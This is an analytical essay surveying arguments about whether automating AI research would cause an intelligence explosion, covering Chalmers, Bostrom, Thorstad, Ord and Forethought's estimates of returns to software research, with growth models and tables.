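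METR has tried a broader measure that puts all costs into dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human above it. METR applied the measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. It estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. METR then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and the six models' estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

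These models are older than the one that led on *TasteVal*, and the contest started from a program that experts had already improved 78 times, so the results don't conflict. Most of the human hours in the contest went into ideas that failed, and a test of experimental judgement doesn't count that time.

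## Whether an intelligence explosion needs accelerating progress as a premise

There are two separate arguments that AI progress will accelerate. One is that because technology, output or AI capability has grown at a rising rate, the rate will keep rising. The other is that a new feedback loop will begin once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. Every improvement in the systems will then also improve the research, so progress will speed up whether or not it was accelerating before. I. J. Good made the second argument in 1965 without using any figures on past progress.

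Evidence can weaken the argument from accelerating progress without weakening the argument for an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Transistor counts grew by a steady 41% a year for half a century, which counts against extrapolating a rising growth rate. But people designed those chips, so the figure is little evidence about research by machines. Sandberg likewise doubts that historical data can support or refute an intelligence explosion. Proof that world output had grown hyperbolically since 10,000 BC would also do little to support Good's argument. It would suggest that more people produce more ideas, but his argument requires machines that produce better machines.

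A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a loop, in which a system's output later becomes its input, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or training compute. Such loops are common. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips run better tools for designing chips. Progress under Moore's law nevertheless continued at a constant rate.

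A break in history doesn't require acceleration either. In Sandberg's linear takeover, machines pass the human level at a constant speed. Suppose machine intelligence starts at 0 and gains 2 points a year, while nearly all people score between 95 and 105. Machines would stay below almost everyone for 47.5 years, then overtake almost everyone in the next five.

An economic model by Hanson, which Sandberg also summarises, has a similar structure. At first AI costs too much to replace workers, and businesses buy ordinary computers that make human labour more valuable. The price of AI falls steadily, and once it drops below wages, machines replace workers and wages fall along with the price. Output then grows at least ten times as fast as it does now, partly because factories can build machines to meet demand while people take years to grow up. Hanson does not assume that technology improves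 any faster as the economy speeds up. Growth jumps because the falling price crosses a threshold, and earlier trends in output would not predict the jump.

### Chalmers's generations

Chalmers (2010) set out the feedback argument premise by premise in *The Singularity*. He argued that AI of at least human level will exist before long, that AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, will follow soon after, and that AI++, which is far beyond human level, will follow soon after that. Each step can fail if a disaster intervenes, nobody wants to take it or somebody prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the argument allows for a very slow explosion.

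The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and can build a machine with 110. The thesis implies that this machine can build one with at least 121, and that the next can build one with at least 133. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as people.

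These premises don't involve past progress or time. If every generation takes two years to design, intelligence grows at a constant rate of 10% every two years, and the 49 generations take 98 years. Chalmers gets a faster result from a separate premise about hardware. If each generation also runs twice as fast as the one before, the design times are two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. He stresses that intelligence and speed could each grow without the other. His intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require the growth rate to have risen in the past, and the slow version doesn't require it to rise in the future either.

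The thesis does need a scale of intelligence on which ratios have meaning. If we subtract 50 from every score in the example, the first three systems have 50, 60 and 71. The first step is now a gain of 20% and the second a gain of 18%, so the thesis fails, although the machines are the same. Squaring every score doesn't affect whether the thesis holds, because it squares both the ratio between two designers and the ratio between their machines. The thesis therefore requires a logarithmic interval scale, and "a hundred times as intelligent" requires a ratio scale. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He asks for a measure that agrees with our intuitions, but this is a weak constraint because few people have any intuition about what 10% more intelligence would be.

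Chalmers's version without intelligence is better. It replaces intelligence with any capacity, such as programming, that improves the ability to create systems with more of the same capacity. The explosion matters if some other capacity that people care about, such as doing science, rises past any given level once programming ability is high enough. This second condition requires only that levels of each capacity can be ranked. Whether scientific ability would rise with programming ability in this way is a factual question that Chalmers considers open.

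The proportionality thesis can fail through diminishing returns. If a first gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain is only about 21%. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design skill rather than intelligence. Both objections seem logically right to me, and they leave the thesis with little support, though they don't refute it. Chalmers expects that if anything stops the process, it will most likely be a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

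### Bostrom's eighteen months

Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, divides the design effort that goes into a system by the difficulty of improving it:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposes that people have doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Since each doubling adds more units than the last, recalcitrance must have fallen in proportion to 1/I, where I is the level of intelligence. He then supposes that the system also contributes effort, in proportion to I. Under these assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

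These figures fit the equation

I′ = a·I·(1 + I), with a = (ln 2)/18 per month

In the bracket, the 1 is the constant human effort and the I is the system's own effort. Human effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months forever, but adding the system's effort makes intelligence infinite in 18 months. The past trend in this model is an ordinary exponential, so Bostrom does not need to assume that past growth rates rose, but he does need to assume that effort stayed constant while capacity doubled.

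Thorstad disputes that claim by citing the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising and that the model would not even produce exponential growth. This doesn't follow for chips, because Bostrom measures effort per added unit, while Bloom and colleagues measure effort per percentage gain. Each researcher added far more transistors a year in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity for chips is proportional to A^(−0.2). If effort rises in proportion to A, then A′ is proportional to A^1.8, and A still becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth would instead fade under their estimate for the whole US economy, where research productivity falls far more steeply.

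Thorstad's second and stronger objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

This is the last of five reasons Thorstad gives for doubting the growth assumptions. He starts with the burden of proof, arguing that growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is an extraordinary claim, and that a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make it credible. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's eighteen months, but it has less force against someone who expects research to go ten times as fast for a few years.

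Thorstad then argues that ideas become harder to find for machines as well as people. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in yields per acre fell by 15%. He allows that AI systems may cope better than human researchers with a growing body of knowledge, but even a slight rise in difficulty becomes large after many rounds of self-improvement.

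Bottlenecks and physical limits are further obstacles. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. According to Thorstad, the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Growth must therefore end, but it is unclear from these limits where. Chalmers accepts that there are limits, but thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near them. Physical limits constrain hardware more than software, which developers can improve on existing chips.

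The remaining claim is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what that could mean. His main evidence is a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

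### What a chess rating measures

For chess and Go, that conclusion depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, and ignoring draws,

odds of winning = 10^(rating difference / 400)

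The table follows a program whose rating rises in equal steps against an opponent that never improves.

| Rating advantage | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of winning | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Share of games won | 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its share of games won is close to its maximum after the first step. Thorstad challenges defenders of the singularity to name a performance measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning at chess are such a measure.

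A weaker version of his point about slower growth still holds. Suppose computing power doubles every two years and each doubling adds 50 rating points. The odds then rise by 33% every two years and take almost five years to double. They grow exponentially, but much more slowly than computing power.

Changing the scale does not help in every field in the survey. In weather forecasting, small errors grow roughly exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecast requires multiplying the precision by about the same factor. Farmers need those extra days, and measuring progress on a different scale does not provide them. Defenders of the singularity also cannot insist on measuring progress by odds if they object to others insisting on ratings.

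More importantly, neither scale directly measures a system's ability to improve itself. A chess program that wins a million games for every loss is no better at designing chess programs than a weaker one. An intelligence explosion depends on how much additional research a better system can do, and asking that doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

### A jump without an explosion

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and a philosopher co-author, replies to recent critics. It distinguishes a weak from a strong version of the hypothesis. Both predict rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but the strong version depends on demanding assumptions about growth like those Thorstad disputes. The paper argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and is less exposed to the objections. It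 also defends the strong version, using data on machine learning and a growth model for automated research.

Davidson and Daniel Eth make a similar division in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that soon after AI systems can do all the work of AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would become much faster. They treat whether it would then keep accelerating as a separate question.

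Suppose the larger workforce makes progress ten times as fast and the pace then stays constant. The world still gets ten years of AI progress in one year. If progress instead becomes harder and slows to its old pace after two years, most of the gain has already happened. Falling research productivity is therefore a much better objection to endless acceleration than to a large jump. But the weak version is incomplete, because a jump that soon fades may end well short of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

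### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would keep accelerating if computer hardware stayed fixed and only software improved. Software here includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. The answer depends on one number, the returns parameter r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

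The threshold is r = 1. Let A be software efficiency and R the total research effort so far, both starting at 1, so that A = R^r. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency means twice as many automated researchers, so research accumulates in proportion to A:

R′ = s·R^r

This is the feedback equation from the growth models, so R and A become infinite at a finite date only if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

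While people still do the research, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought collects estimates of software growth. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed to that. For image recognition, the halving time was 15 or 16 months. Eth and Davidson settle on six months for language models. At that pace, r is above 1 if research effort grows less than fourfold a year. At 14 months, the slow end of the interval for training, effort would have to grow less than 1.8-fold a year. They conclude that software has probably outpaced research effort.

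The estimate depends heavily on the choice of field. In a broad survey of algorithms, also cited by Forethought, nearly half of the algorithm families had barely improved in decades. Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models, which is reasonable because these are the most likely to do the research. But their estimate therefore comes from a short and unusually successful period in which people did nearly all the work.

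*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits r into efficiency returns and capability returns. Efficiency returns describe how quickly a fixed stock of chips supplies more AI labour for tasks that AI can already do. Capability returns describe how quickly the tasks that only people can do stop limiting research. Both must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion. With efficiency returns alone, research is still limited by the tasks that only people can do, and with capability returns alone, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

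Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their ranges of uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% is best read as reflecting how little is known.

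The table shows what different values of r would mean. It assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling the research effort doubles the pace of progress, and that the next doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| Returns r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to a thousandfold gain | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long | about 1,800 years | none |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 7.2 years | none |
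| 1 | the same | 5 years | none |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 4.1 years | after 11 years |
| 2.52 | 34% shorter | 1.4 years | after 1.5 years |

Raising r from just below 1 to just above it changes little by itself. A thousandfold gain takes 7.2 years when r is 0.9 and 4.1 years when r is 1.07, although only the second case counts as an explosion. A larger workforce at the start shortens every time in the table by the same factor, so if it made progress ten times as fast, both gains would arrive within nine months. For anyone preparing for such a change, the size of this initial speedup may matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

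### Copies, compute and the length of the loop

In all these models, the number of researchers is the number of copies that a stock of chips can run, but a thousand copies may not contribute as much as a thousand researchers. Copies of one system have the same blind spots, while science often advances through disagreement between people with different training. Davidson's co-author has replied that hiring has its own diminishing returns. A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to accept less and less talented ones, whereas copies of its best engineer are all equally good and can learn different things after copying. This is a good answer for the first few copies but less convincing for a laboratory of a million.

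Copies also cannot make up for missing ability. Tadepalli points out that in the standard growth model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so in his own model, extra copies add nothing on tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do half of all research tasks, research output is at most about six times what the human researchers would produce alone, even with unlimited computing power. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Thorstad's tenfold limit is the special case in which extra work on one task can never compensate for too little work on another.

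Another objection is that limited computing power could prevent an explosion, because AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline estimate, companies could easily replace computing power with research labour, so a fixed stock of chips need not stop an explosion. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest current models, computing power may remain a bottleneck even after AI takes over the thinking. Eth and Davidson hope that more efficient algorithms will reduce the computing power that experiments need, but this helps only if results from small experiments also hold for large models.

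The stock of chips may also grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two further feedback loops, in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. They call the simulation simple, and the six-year figure assumes that AI trends continue.

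Ord raises an obstacle that most of these models leave out, the "generation time" it takes to go round the loop once. Training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. If the generation time has any lower limit above zero, only finitely many rounds fit before a given date, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. If each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and capability becomes infinite even if every round adds only one unit.

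A rising growth rate therefore does not indicate that a blow-up is coming. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Ord adds that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether a process will blow up, because that depends on what happens at levels it has not yet reached. This limitation applies both to the estimates of r and to any curve fitted to past data.

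Ord considers one path particularly plausible. AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens the time each AI generation takes, and the growth rate rises until that time cannot get any shorter. After that, capability grows exponentially at the faster pace of automated research, then levels off towards a ceiling. The growth rate rises only while machines are taking over the research. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their generations take, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.
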